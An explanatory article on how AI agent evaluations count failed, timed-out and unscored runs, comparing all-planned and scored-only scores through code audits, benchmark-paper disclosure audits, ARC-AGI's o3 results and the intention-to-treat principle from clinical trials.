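# Failed runs, token counts and reproducibility in evaluations of AI agents

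## How an agent evaluation is run and how runs fail

In an evaluation of an AI agent, a language model works through tasks that take many steps, like repairing software, booking a train journey or processing a refund. The agent calls a tool, such as a command line or a database query, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or runs out of time. A grading program then checks what it achieved. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarks as Software* that the scores shape product claims and research investment.

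An evaluation score usually summarizes hundreds or thousands of attempts, some of which end before producing anything to judge. The model provider may refuse a request, the software environment may fail to start, or the model's reply may be in a format that the surrounding code cannot read. Evaluators then have to decide whether to count the attempt as a failure, exclude it from the average or retry it, and their choice can change which agent scores higher.

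A run is one attempt by an agent at a task; some research groups call it a trial, rollout or episode. The harness is the code that runs the tasks, calls the model and the tools, handles errors and computes the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides it into an evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the results, and an agent harness, or scaffold, which lets a model act as an agent by passing it inputs and carrying out its tool calls.

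### From the container to the grade

In Harbor, an open-source framework from the team behind the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, a coding task consists of an instruction, a container and a test script. The container is an isolated software environment with the files and programs the agent will need. The run begins when the harness starts the container.

Sometimes the agent doesn't start. *TerminalWorld* (2026), another benchmark of command-line tasks, lists three causes: large containers exceeded the startup limit, the terminal session failed to initialize, or the harness could not install the agent's software inside the container. Installation failures can affect only agents that run inside the container, so Harbor's reference agent, Terminus-2, avoids them because it runs outside and needs no installation.

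Next the harness sends the instruction to the model, usually through a provider's API, the interface that lets other programs use its models. The provider may reject the request because the harness has exceeded a rate limit, may respond too late, or may be down. The harness can cause some of these failures by opening too many connections at once. *Handling Errors*, part of the manual for Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives an example of retrying a failed evaluation with fewer simultaneous connections, in case too many had triggered the rate limit. Providers also change their interfaces. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that several scaffolds stopped working when OpenAI removed one argument from the API for two of its models during the collection of the paper's 21,730 runs.

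A model's reply can be empty, blocked by a content filter, or cut off because the model has used up the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) that the harness allows for one reply. What happens next depends on the harness and its settings. By default, Inspect continues the run after a blocked reply and the grader scores whatever the agent produced, but researchers can switch on an option that turns refusals into errors. According to UK AISI, Inspect's text-matching scorers mark an empty final answer as incorrect and label it "no_response", so people reading the log can tell it from an ordinary mistake.

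If text does arrive, the harness has to find a tool call in it. Models write tool calls in a set format, and a parser failure occurs when the software cannot read a reply in that format. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models on everyday, office and technical tasks. One of them, a small version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, made 72 runs, and 64 of these runs ended with a reply that contained text but no recognized tool call. In 60 of those 64, the text was a tool call in an XML-like style that the server software did not parse, and it often broke off after the function name or a single parameter. The server parsed calls normally in 202 of the model's 277 replies, but one unreadable call was enough to end a run, and the model completed none of the 24 tasks in their basic version. Zhu and colleagues kept those results but commented that they mainly reflect how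 well the model's format fit that version of the parser.

After reading a call, the harness executes it and returns the result to the model. Errors at this point are often part of the task. In AGIBenchmark, a call with a bad argument returns a message explaining what was wrong, and the agent can try again; only an unexpected exception in the tool's own code counts as a defect of the benchmark. *InfraBench* (2026) tests agents on operating computer infrastructure, where they can also break their own environment. If an agent breaks a network route or disables an interface, the benchmark grades the run by the checks that fail as a result, so the agent cannot get a retry by causing the damage.

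The cycle of prompt, reply, call and result repeats until the agent reports that it has finished or reaches a limit. The harness can log every message, tool call, result, timing, error and token count, and this log is called the trace of the run. Providers sort tokens into several categories, which they bill differently. AGIBenchmark allowed each run 48 requests to the model, 64 executed tool calls and 98,304 output tokens, and the token limit ended 23 of its 1,080 runs. Time limits matter far more on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the unsuccessful runs had timed out. The share ranged from 18% under Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% under Anthropic's Claude Code.

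A run that hits a limit still leaves files behind, and the harness can grade them. Buchanan and colleagues graded timed-out runs and found that 11.8% passed. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on configuring deployment environments, step or time limits stopped 226 of 952 graded runs, and 123 of those 226 had solved the task. Presumably the agents had done the work but had not yet declared it finished.

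The grader runs last, and it can fail too. It is usually a test script and sometimes a second language model that acts as judge. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists five Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests timed out at every effort setting. A judge model is called through an API, so it can hit a rate limit of its own; Microsoft's evaluation tools print how many rows contain judge errors. If the judge answers but gives no readable verdict, UK AISI's *custom scorers* describes how to leave the run unscored, and Inspect's averages then skip it. But if the agent's answer lacks the required pattern, Inspect's pattern-matching scorers mark it incorrect, so the run still counts in the average.

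The whole evaluation process can also crash, interrupting many runs at once, if it runs out of memory or the power fails. Inspect keeps unsaved results in a separate database for three days after such a crash. By default, it recovers the runs that were still in progress and records them as cancelled errors, and a later retry can run them again.

### Failed runs and wrong answers

A wrong answer comes from a run in which the machinery worked. The agent finished and the grader checked the final state, but that state did not meet the conditions of the task. A failed run instead ends in an error or without a usable answer, and it may reveal little or nothing about the agent's ability. Researchers call it an infrastructure failure when they trace the cause to the provider, the network, the container or the harness.

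Benchmarks differ in which runs they count as errors and which as ordinary failures. *TerminalWorld* counts an attempt as an error if the harness fails before the agent can first act, and as an ordinary failure if the agent starts work but reaches the time limit without a correct result. Zhu and colleagues assigned every run exactly one terminal reason by a fixed rule. They graded runs that ended in truncated replies, unparsed tool calls or exhausted budgets in the same way as finished runs. They would have rerun any run that ended in a server error or framework error, or left no gradable state, once with the same random seed and kept both records, but none of the 1,080 retained runs ended that way. Harbor sorts errors into categories, including "undecided". Marin, an open-source language-model project that uses Harbor, leaves runs with undecided errors ungraded and counts them against a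 completion threshold, according to its *harbor integration* documentation.

These cases can be common. Before analyzing how agents fail on Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues excluded roughly 27% of the runs in their source data because of runner failures, provider interruptions, authentication errors, sandbox crashes and similar problems.

### Cells, coverage and two scores

Researchers plan an evaluation as a grid. Each cell is one combination of agent, task, condition and repetition, and each run is an attempt to fill a cell. AGIBenchmark's grid has 1,080 cells, 72 for each of 15 models. For each model, 24 cells use the basic version of the tasks, 24 use the same tasks with a correction that arrives midway, and 24 use twelve of the tasks, twice each, with an ambiguous reply from one of the tools. If the harness reruns a cell after a server error, the number of runs increases but the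 number of cells doesn't, so cells are a steadier denominator than runs.

Let *N* be the number of planned cells, *n* the number that received a score, and *k* the number of successes. Then:

- coverage = *n* / *N*
- all-planned score = *k* / *N*
- scored-only score = *k* / *n*

The all-planned score counts every cell without a score as zero, while the scored-only score excludes them. The all-planned score equals the scored-only score multiplied by coverage, the share of planned cells that have a score. The two are therefore equal when coverage is 100%, and the gap between them grows as coverage falls.

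Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, use these definitions for SafeActBench, a benchmark of agents that take consequential actions such as issuing refunds. Their main experiment ran each of ten agents three times on 656 cases and had full coverage, so its two scores are equal. A smaller experiment compared judging an action from supplied evidence with gathering that evidence first. It produced scores for 1,786 of 1,980 planned runs, a coverage of 90.2%. Of the 194 missing runs, 184 belonged to the two agents built on the model Qwen3.8, whose joint coverage was about 54%. Lin and colleagues reported the coverage of those two agents but withheld their accuracy.

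Coverage depends on which runs a harness scores, and a failed run may well receive a score. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a scorer can return a verdict, which enters the denominator; raise an error, which produces no score; or mark the run as unscored. *InfraBench* reports a run as uncovered if the environment is too damaged for the grader to work, but still gives it a zero. A worked example in MASEval's *exception handling*, the manual of an evaluation library, has 100 tasks, of which 92 received a score and 60 succeeded. The library prints a success rate of 65.22% (60 out of 92) rather than 60% (60 out of 100). The 92 include runs with errors that the library attributes to the agent, but exclude runs with errors from the environment or the simulated user.

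A gap of five points may look harmless as long as it affects every agent equally. It need not. Suppose that two agents, A and B, each have 100 planned cells:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned cells | 100 | 100 |
| Scored cells | 90 | 98 |
| Successes | 54 | 57 |
| Scored cells without success | 36 | 41 |
| Coverage | 90% | 98% |
| All-planned score | 54% | 57% |
| Scored-only score | 60% | 58.2% |

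B leads by three points if all planned cells count, and A leads by 1.8 points if only scored cells do. The agents' behavior is the same in both of the last two rows. Dropping the unscored cells raises A's score by six points, because A lost ten cells, and B's by little more than one. In relative terms, A's scored-only score is about 3% higher than B's, but B's coverage is about 9% higher than A's, so B leads when all planned cells count. A's ten missing cells could have contained anywhere from zero to ten successes, and the number can't be determined from the counts alone. Researchers can report this range as worst-case bounds.

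Researchers hold three views on how to report failed runs. Some think every planned run should count, so that failed runs stay in the denominator. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* follows this approach and excluded no result because of an error. Others think researchers should exclude or rerun failures that arose outside the agent. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a benchmark on changing business rules, treats sandbox timeouts, grader errors and provider outages this way. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) argue in *Rollout Cards* that researchers should publish the full record of the runs together with the reporting rule, the procedure that turned those runs into a score. They checked 50 code repositories and found none that gave a count of failed runs beside the headline score.

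## What published agent results leave out

Masters and colleagues based their audit of 50 repositories, published in May 2026, on source code. Papers seldom explain what happened to runs that crashed, but many harnesses are open source, and their code shows how crashed runs are handled.

### How the audit worked

Masters and colleagues included a repository if its developers had changed it within the past year and its own code calculated a number that a paper would cite. The second condition excluded OpenHands, a coding agent whose evaluation code is in a separate repository. Popularity wasn't a criterion, so the sample includes SciCode, which had about 150 stars on GitHub, as well as FastChat and aider, which had around 40,000. The team chose the repositories by hand within five groups, so the results describe these 50 and not agent software in general. Fifteen are frameworks for reinforcement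 learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. A few others, such as the text-embedding benchmark MTEB, don't evaluate agents.

In April 2026 the team copied each repository and noted the exact version, so anyone can look up the same lines of code. They accepted a claim only if the cited lines showed the behavior directly. They then scored each repository for severity from 0 to 3.

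| Severity | Meaning | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A failure changes the number that a paper would cite | 11 | SWE-bench, BFCL, FastChat |
| 2 | The code mishandles failures, and readers can't tell from the published results | 31 | WebArena, SWE-agent, aider |
| 1 | The software logs failures but leaves them out of the denominator, with no count by category | 9 | Inspect AI, HELM, OSWorld |
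| 0 | All failures appear beside the score | 0 | none |

The entries add up to 51 because simple-evals, a collection of benchmark scripts from OpenAI, appears twice. Its code for the question-answering test SimpleQA scored 3 and the rest scored 1.

The audit's main finding is that no repository shows failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score by default, so the bottom row is empty. The information may still exist elsewhere. For example, readers can work out the share of missing results in HELM, a broad language-model benchmark, from its full output files but not from its headline report.

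The severity scale measures how well a failure is hidden, regardless of whether the error raises or lowers the reported result. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, drops crashed tasks from its average, while aider, a coding assistant with its own benchmark, counts them as zeros. Both scored 2 on the severity scale. BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, scored 3, although it also counts an unreadable call as a failure and keeps it in the denominator. Researchers who think every planned run should count would accept the arithmetic of aider and BFCL and object only to the missing count of failures.

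The severity scale also does not measure the share of runs lost, because Masters and colleagues read the code that handles crashes but did not measure how often crashes occur. A repository with severity 1 may lose a tenth of its runs while one with severity 3 loses one in a thousand.

### Seven ways to lose a failed run

Masters and colleagues describe seven recurring patterns in the code. The simplest is averaging only the tasks that received a score. When a WebArena task crashes, the harness logs the exception and moves on to the next task. The headline score is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores, so the crashed task is left out of both. WebArena prints this average without the share of tasks that were scored.

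Some runs are left out of averages because the harness saves a result only if the run exits cleanly. According to the audit, pressing the interrupt key can make mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent, skip the step that saves its work. The task is then missing from the file that researchers submit for grading, so the grader receives no record of the failure.

An exception in one tool call can also discard the entire run, including every turn the agent had already completed. Long tasks would be affected most, since they have more calls that can fail and more completed turns to lose. The audit's notes on individual repositories don't attribute this pattern to any of them, so it is the least documented of the seven.

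When a judge model's reply is unreadable, evaluation software assigns it a fixed result, which can distort scores. FastChat, the code behind the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena rankings, searches the reply for a number in brackets. If there is none, it records −1, and a later step removes every −1 before taking the mean. OpenAI's Evals library gives an unreadable verdict the lowest available score, so a model whose answers often lead to unreadable verdicts would lose points in Evals but not in FastChat. In simple-evals, an unreadable verdict on a SimpleQA question becomes "not attempted", and the accuracy figure that the audit examined leaves out unattempted questions.

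Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because the scores are used to train the model. Prime Intellect's verifiers framework gives a run zero reward if the reward function crashes. Suppose an agent attempts a task four times, succeeding twice and failing once, and the reward function crashes on the fourth attempt. The three valid attempts have a mean reward of 0.67, but counting the crash as zero lowers the mean to 0.5. Training compares each attempt with the group's mean, so each success scores 0.5 above average instead of 0.33, and the crashed attempt is treated as a failure even if the agent solved the task.

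Some training frameworks also discard a group of attempts if all of them earned the same reward. This makes sense for training, since such a group doesn't show which attempt was better. But if researchers publish the average of the remaining groups, that average omits the tasks the agent always solves and those it never solves. In RAGEN, a framework for training agents over many turns, this filter can skip an entire training step.

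In the last pattern, a harness's mistakes affect the next model, because developers often build training data by keeping only the runs that the harness marked as correct, including any it marked wrongly. The audit's main example is ToolBench, a benchmark and training set for calling web services. Its code randomly marks as valid some of the runs in which the agent gave up, and a later step selects training examples by that mark alone. As a result, the model ToolLLaMA was trained partly on failed runs labeled as successes.

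### One timeout in four harnesses

To show how much the rule can matter, Masters and colleagues compared four programs that run SWE-bench. This benchmark gives an agent a real issue from a software project, applies the patch that the agent writes, and runs the project's tests in a container. Suppose the container times out in the middle of the tests, and the evaluation has *N* tasks. The audit gives these results for the affected task:

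| Harness | Treatment in the audit | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Official SWE-bench | Counts the timeout as a failure | 0 of *N* |
| verifiers | May recover through a retry | up to 1 of *N* |
| SWE-agent | Removes the task from the submitted file | 0 of *N* − 1 |
| mini-swe-agent | Never saves the task | 0 of *N* − 1 |

The treatment of timeouts barely affects an agent's score when there is only one, but it can matter a lot when there are many. If an agent solves 250 of 500 tasks and one of the others times out, its score is 50.0% in the official harness, which counts the timeout as a failure, 50.1% if the task is left out of the total, and 50.2% if a retry succeeds. With the same 250 successes and fifty timeouts, the score is still 50.0% in the official harness, but it is 55.6% if those tasks are left out and 60.0% if every retry succeeds.

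The four harnesses do treat failures differently, but the audit doesn't establish that one identical timeout would produce these results. Masters and colleagues derived the example from the code without triggering a timeout, and the code they cite deals with different moments in a run. The retry in verifiers covers the step that fetches the test specification, so it may not cover tests that time out later. SWE-agent removes a task if the agent crashes or exceeds its cost limit, which happens before grading begins. Mini-swe-agent loses a task when someone interrupts the program. If the container times out during the tests, after the agent has submitted its patch, neither SWE-agent nor mini-swe-agent should drop the task.

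The audit also claims that SWE-bench's official harness removes tasks with an empty patch from the denominator and that no output field reveals it. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* contradicts this. It defines the total as the number of tasks in the chosen dataset, and the summary file lists empty patches, errors and missing predictions separately, next to the number of resolved tasks. The file also counts likely infrastructure failures, such as a browser that never started, and ambiguous failures, which could stem from the environment or the patch. According to the guide, these two counts "never remove anything from the total". SWE-bench's leaderboard defines the headline figure as the percentage of task instances solved, and the Verified version has 500 instances.

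Masters and colleagues probably confused two lists in their audit. The harness does skip empty patches when selecting tests to run, because there is nothing to test, but an untested task can still count as unresolved. A calculation elsewhere in the audit supports this reading. SWE-agent and Agentless, two systems built on the same version of GPT-4o, are 15.6 points apart in their published results on SWE-bench Verified. Masters and colleagues get this gap only if they count tasks without a submitted patch as unresolved (50 of 500 for SWE-agent and 4 of 500 for Agentless). Without those tasks, the gap is 13.3 points.

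The guide is undated, so it may describe a newer version than the one the team copied in April 2026. If the summary file already had these counts in April, SWE-bench deserved a much better score than 3, and the finding of "none of 50" should perhaps be "one of 50". Even so, the leaderboard gives a percentage rather than these counts, which are in a file on the evaluator's computer.

At least one program outside the audit's sample reports both kinds of score. According to its *SWEbench User Guide*, AISBench, an evaluation toolkit that runs SWE-bench, writes a results file containing the share of all tasks that were resolved, the share of submitted tasks that were resolved, and the number of errors. Readers can therefore see whether the choice of denominator matters.

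Masters and colleagues also have a stake in their result, because they propose their own publication format to fill the gap. In their favor, they tied each label to a fixed version of the code, so others can catch mistakes. They also report that maintainers have acknowledged seven bugs. The SWE-bench entry is a reason to check other entries the same way before citing them.

### Inspect AI's error settings

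Inspect AI, UK AISI's framework, came closest to a good example in the audit. It scored 1 because it stops at errors by default but, according to the audit, silently loses them if researchers turn that off. Its developers update it often, and Inspect's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases between October 6 and October 31 alone, the last about half a year after the audited version.

According to the current documentation, Inspect by default ends an evaluation at the first error in any sample (its term for a task in the dataset) and gives the log the status "error". The log keeps the completed samples, so researchers can rerun only the ones that failed. With this setting, an evaluation that finishes normally has lost no samples to errors, but its average can still omit samples for which a judge model gave an unreadable verdict, because Inspect doesn't treat that as an error.

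A strict default is inconvenient when an API is unreliable, so researchers can loosen it. According to UK AISI, a setting of 0.1 allows errors in up to 10% of samples, a setting of 5 allows five failed samples, and "False" allows any number. Inspect doesn't score the failed samples, but it shows warnings in the terminal and in its log viewer, so "silently" is too harsh for the current version.

The average still covers only the samples that were scored. UK AISI gives an example with four samples: a correct answer, an incorrect answer, an error during scoring and an unreadable verdict from a judge model. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, with two scored samples and one unscored sample. The scoring error appears only in the record of its own sample, so readers who add the scored and unscored samples would count three planned samples instead of four. Accuracy over all four planned samples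 would be 25%.

Averaging repeated runs can hide a missing score. Suppose an agent runs a task twice, and one run succeeds while the other is left unscored. By default, Inspect averages the runs, ignoring the unscored one, before it counts scored and unscored samples. It therefore reports a score of 100%, with one scored sample and no unscored ones. The log still shows which run has no score, so a careful reader can find it.

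Researchers can also score runs that crashed by using the option "score_on_error", which sends the grader whatever the agent had produced before the crash. If the error in the four-sample example had occurred while the agent was working, and its partial result was wrong, accuracy would be one in three instead of one in two. Some benchmarks need this option because they count a crash as a legitimate failure. The grader must be able to handle incomplete data; if it crashes too, the sample gets no score.

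Another option, "retry_on_error", repeats a failed sample up to a chosen number of times and stores the earlier errors with the final result. UK AISI warns that retries can distort the score. If a bug in the agent appears only with certain inputs, the agent gets extra chances to succeed on those inputs. The manual recommends checking whether the retried samples scored differently from the others. Since version 0.3.287, a retry resumes from the sample's latest checkpoint.

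An Inspect log can have the status "success" even when some samples have no score. An evaluation that tolerates errors can finish with that status. After the whole process crashes, researchers can also mark hanging samples as terminated so that Inspect doesn't keep rerunning them. If all other samples are final, the log's status then changes to "success". Researchers can set a limit to avoid closing an evaluation this way after, for example, a provider outage interrupted most of its samples.

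The audit's criticism therefore applies more narrowly to Inspect. Inspect saves enough data to reconstruct the coverage, but its headline metric leaves out errors, and its counts can overstate how many planned runs have a score. Researchers who publish an Inspect result would need to add the version, the error settings and the number of failed cells themselves.

### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

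Most readers of a paper never open its code or logs. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) asked whether a reader could tell from a paper and its public repository what had been run. They had tried to reconcile two reports whose results differed by about ten points for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon of reading, they knew that the scaffolds differed, but not whether the results were comparable.

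The scoring covered eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced static benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions without acting in an environment. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields, and its overall score is the unweighted average of the fields that apply.

| Field | What the auditors looked for | Agent mean | Static mean |
|---|---|---|---|
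| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact container image | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Named categories with counts, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

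Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the eight agent papers. None of the papers received any credit for reporting cost. None fully identified its harness, mainly because none gave the container image's digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents. Several gave a tag, but a developer can later attach the same tag to a different image.

AgentBench was the only agent paper to earn full marks for reporting failures. It reports how often runs in its eight environments ended because they exceeded the context limit, used an invalid format, took an invalid action or reached the task limit, and how often they completed normally. The SWE-bench paper discusses typical weaknesses of the models' patches but doesn't count them, and it received 0.

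The comparison between agent and static papers is less reliable than the two means suggest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's numbers show that the harness field, which static benchmarks don't have, raises the agent mean, although they write that the field lowers it. Without that field, the agent mean is 0.36.

The cost scores are also inconsistent. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computing power and carbon emissions of training. The SWE-bench paper reports the training time of its own model, 20 hours on four graphics processors, but got 0 because it doesn't report the cost of running the evaluation. If only evaluation costs counted, MBPP would also get 0 and the mean for static benchmarks would fall from 0.66 to 0.59, leaving a smaller but still clear gap.

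The audit covered only the abstracts and the repositories' introductory pages for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, because a web conversion of the papers had failed. It would have missed any costs or failure counts in the body of either paper. The finding that agent papers omit cost is therefore based on the other six papers. Without OSWorld and MLE-bench, the agent mean would be 0.40.

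A single auditor scored each paper in one pass, although the text also describes a disagreement between the two authors, Moghadasi and Ghaderi, over AgentBench's inference settings. They name three close calls, and deciding each the other way would keep the mean score for agent papers between 0.36 and 0.39. The individual scores are less reliable than the average, and neither measures whether an experiment was sound. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call their work a pilot and think a representative audit would need 50 to 100 papers and a second auditor.

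The choice of papers limits the audit more than the choice of auditors does. All twelve papers introduce a benchmark, whereas most published agent results come from later papers, company announcements and leaderboards. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect recent SWE-bench results to score higher on the harness field because their authors describe their scaffolds, but they didn't check. Leaderboards don't necessarily provide such details. Martinez and Franch (2025) point out in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* that a submission to SWE-bench doesn't require detailed documentation.

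Both audits cover AgentBench but rate it very differently. Its paper has the best failure table of the eight, but according to Masters and colleagues, its code calculates accuracy only over results without an error. The paper shows how the runs ended, but readers would have to read the code to learn that some runs may be missing from the score.

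## The view that every planned run should count

Researchers who want every planned run to count report the all-planned score, whatever caused a run to fail, because readers then don't have to search the harness's code for runs the evaluator removed.

Someone who asks an agent to refund a duplicate charge and gets an error message still doesn't have the money. That person has little reason to care whether the model reasoned badly, the provider was overloaded or the harness couldn't read a tool call. If a benchmark is meant to estimate how often people get what they asked for, it has to test the model, the scaffold and the API together. That estimate is probably the most useful number for a company deciding whether to deploy an agent, as long as the evaluator's setup resembles the company's own. A company with a higher rate limit than the evaluator's would get fewer errors.

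A fixed denominator also means that the evaluator doesn't have to decide which failures to exclude. Evaluators who do exclude some make different choices. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on making applications run faster, scores a run that exceeds its time or memory limit as the agent's failure, whereas Context2Agent Bench treats sandbox timeouts as arising outside the agent. Buchanan and colleagues, who disclosed how much they removed, kept agent timeouts but dropped timeouts during setup. Other evaluators could change their exclusions after seeing the results without being dishonest, because people who expect a model to do well are more likely to look for an excuse when it crashes. Agent A in the earlier example had 54 successes and ten unscored cells out of 100, so its score would be 54% with a fixed denominator, but could be anything from 54% to 60% if the evaluator chose which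 of the ten errors to excuse.

Excluding failed runs can also hide an agent's weakness. Reasoning models tend to spend longer on hard tasks, so they are more likely to hit a time limit on them. An evaluator who excludes timeouts therefore removes mostly hard tasks, which raises the agent's score.

### o3 and o4-mini in April 2025

The nonprofit ARC Prize publishes the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In the first two versions, a model must work out the rule behind a grid puzzle and return the completed grid. The models use no tools and so don't act as agents, but their answers can go missing in the same way.

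In April 2025 ARC Prize tested two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, the models failed to return most answers. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the number of answers returned and their accuracy on the semi-private tasks, which are used for the leaderboard. The all-planned scores follow from these two figures.

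| Model at high effort | Benchmark | Tasks answered | Accuracy on answered tasks | All-planned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 37 of 100 | 82% | about 30% |
| o4-mini | ARC-AGI-1 | 29 of 100 | 89% | about 26% |
| o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 15 of 120 | 6% | about 1% |
| o4-mini | ARC-AGI-2 | 11 of 120 | 18% | about 2% |

An accuracy of 82% on ARC-AGI-1 would have been a remarkable result, since o3 scored 53% at medium effort. ARC Prize kept the high-effort results off its leaderboard because too few answers had come back and those few were unrepresentative. The earliest answers were right more often than later ones, and the tasks that never returned an answer tended to be ones that models failed at lower effort. ARC Prize still published the partial figures for transparency, but warned that they probably exaggerated the models' ability and were at best an upper bound.

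At medium effort, o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize marked the missing seven as incorrect. This gave o3 a score of 53%, when counting only the returned answers would have given about 57%.

A later post, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, adds a technical explanation for the timeouts. The harness sent only synchronous requests, which keep a connection open until the whole answer is ready, and these consistently timed out at high reasoning settings. By then OpenAI offered a "background mode" for long requests, in which a program submits the request and collects the answer later. The timeouts therefore resulted from both the models' long response times and the harness's use of synchronous requests.

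The same post gives new high-effort scores on ARC-AGI-1 of 60.8% for o3 and 58.7% for o4-mini. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these scores are now useful only for checking the earlier ones. Compared with the new scores, accuracy on answered tasks was 21 points too high for o3 and 30 for o4-mini, while the all-planned scores would have been about 30 and 33 points too low. Counting missing answers as failures therefore estimated the models' ability no better than dropping them did. The worst-case bounds include the new scores, but they are so wide (30% to 93% for o3) that they give very little information.

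The all-planned score was accurate in a narrower sense, because anyone who had sent those 100 puzzles to o3 at high effort, with the same kind of request, would have received about 30 correct answers, compared with 53 at medium effort. It also ranked o3 above o4-mini, as the later scores do, whereas accuracy on answered tasks ranked o4-mini higher. With only two models, the agreement with the later scores may be luck.

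ARC Prize still uses both treatments. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts tasks without a full output as incorrect. But under its current testing policy, ARC Prize may leave out a reasoning level that it can't complete because of API problems such as timeouts, and it promises to state and explain the omission. The policy sets no coverage threshold for choosing between the two treatments, so ARC Prize keeps some discretion.

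### The parallel with clinical trials

Medical researchers have a similar problem. In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment, so the groups are comparable at the start. Some patients then stop taking the drug or switch to another. Under the intention-to-treat principle, researchers analyze all patients in the group to which they were assigned, even if they didn't finish the treatment. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) derives three requirements from the principle: include all relevant subjects, keep them in their original groups, and follow up even those who abandoned the treatment and use their results.

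Patients who drop out of a trial often differ from those who stay. *Handling missing data in RCTs; a review of the top medical journals* gives the example of a toxic drug. If the patients who suffer most drop out, the remaining ones make the drug look more tolerable than it is. ARC Prize's partial results were skewed in the same way, because hard puzzles were more likely to be missing. Benchmarks start with a fairer comparison than trials do, because every agent gets identical tasks, while the groups in a trial are only comparable. Dropping failed runs removes this advantage, since each agent is then graded on its own selection of tasks.

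The parallel with medical trials fails in one respect, because an evaluator can repeat a crashed run by building a new container and starting the same task again. A doctor can't return patients to the state they were in before the trial. Rerunning a task is often cheap, too. The estimated costs in *InfraBench* work out at between two cents and a little over five dollars per attempt. Agent evaluations therefore often have missing outcomes because nobody reran the task, not because the gaps were unavoidable, as they are in medicine.

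The principle also offers less support for scoring missing runs as zero than the comparison suggests. *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data* (Chaplin and Dwan, 2024) separates analyzing people as assigned from measuring the outcome for everyone. Assuming that the treatment failed is only one way to fill in a missing outcome. The FDA guidance likewise distinguishes patients who stop treatment, whose health can still be measured, from patients who leave the study.

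A timed-out run resembles a patient who stopped treatment but came to the final examination. The harness can still grade what the run left behind, and should count the result. A request that the provider rejected before the agent did anything is more like a lost measurement. Chaplin and Dwan describe two ways measurements can be lost. A laboratory may accidentally damage some blood samples, which has nothing to do with the patients' health, or migraine patients may quit because their treatment isn't working, which has a lot to do with it. A rate limit caused by a harness sending requests too quickly is closer to the damaged samples, and o3's timeouts are closer to the migraine patients quitting.

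Trial methodologists haven't settled how to handle missing outcomes either. *Inconsistent Definitions for Intention-To-Treat in Relation to Missing Outcome Data* cites surveys in which up to 75% of trials that reported an intention-to-treat analysis had missing outcomes, which investigators handled in various ways. The paper describes the intention-to-treat principle as conservative in superiority trials, because patients who don't comply make an effective treatment look weaker. Scoring failed runs as zero is conservative in this sense only when a single agent is evaluated, because in a comparison it favors whichever agent had fewer errors.

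### Two protocols from 2026

Lin and colleagues count unscored runs as unsuccessful in the part of their study that compares harnesses. They ran each of five models on the same 570 cases, once with the harness associated with the model and once with Inspect. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher with its own harness than with Inspect, and GLM scored 6.8 points lower. The rule suits this comparison because the harness is part of what they are testing. If one harness crashed more often, dropping its crashed runs would hide a real difference. Every run received a score, so the rule did not affect the results.

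Some of their cases also show that the instruction to count every run is incomplete. In 175 cases of the full benchmark, the agent succeeds by investigating a request and then taking no action. A crashed run also ends without an action, so a careless grader could count it as a success. Lin and colleagues explicitly rule this out. But in a benchmark that reports the share of runs with a harmful action, entering crashes as zeros would make an unreliable agent look safer. Evaluators therefore have to say both that a missing run stays in the denominator and which outcome it receives.

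In their other experiments, on how agents respond to missing evidence, the same researchers calculated rates from completed runs only. Only 11 of 2,073 runs were missing, so the choice hardly mattered. *StopLoss* (2026), a study on predicting when an agent's run will fail, also uses both rules. It excludes runs without a verdict when evaluating its predictors, because a broken grader isn't evidence that the agent failed, but it calculates the agents' solve rates over all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

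InfraBench, whose agents repair servers and networks, applies the fixed denominator more strictly. Each of its 18 agents has 36 scheduled attempts, three on each of 12 tasks. If the environment fails to start or the agent's software doesn't install, the harness tries again without recording a score. Once the agent has control, every attempt counts. The grader runs even after a timeout or an abnormal exit, and an attempt that it can't grade scores zero.

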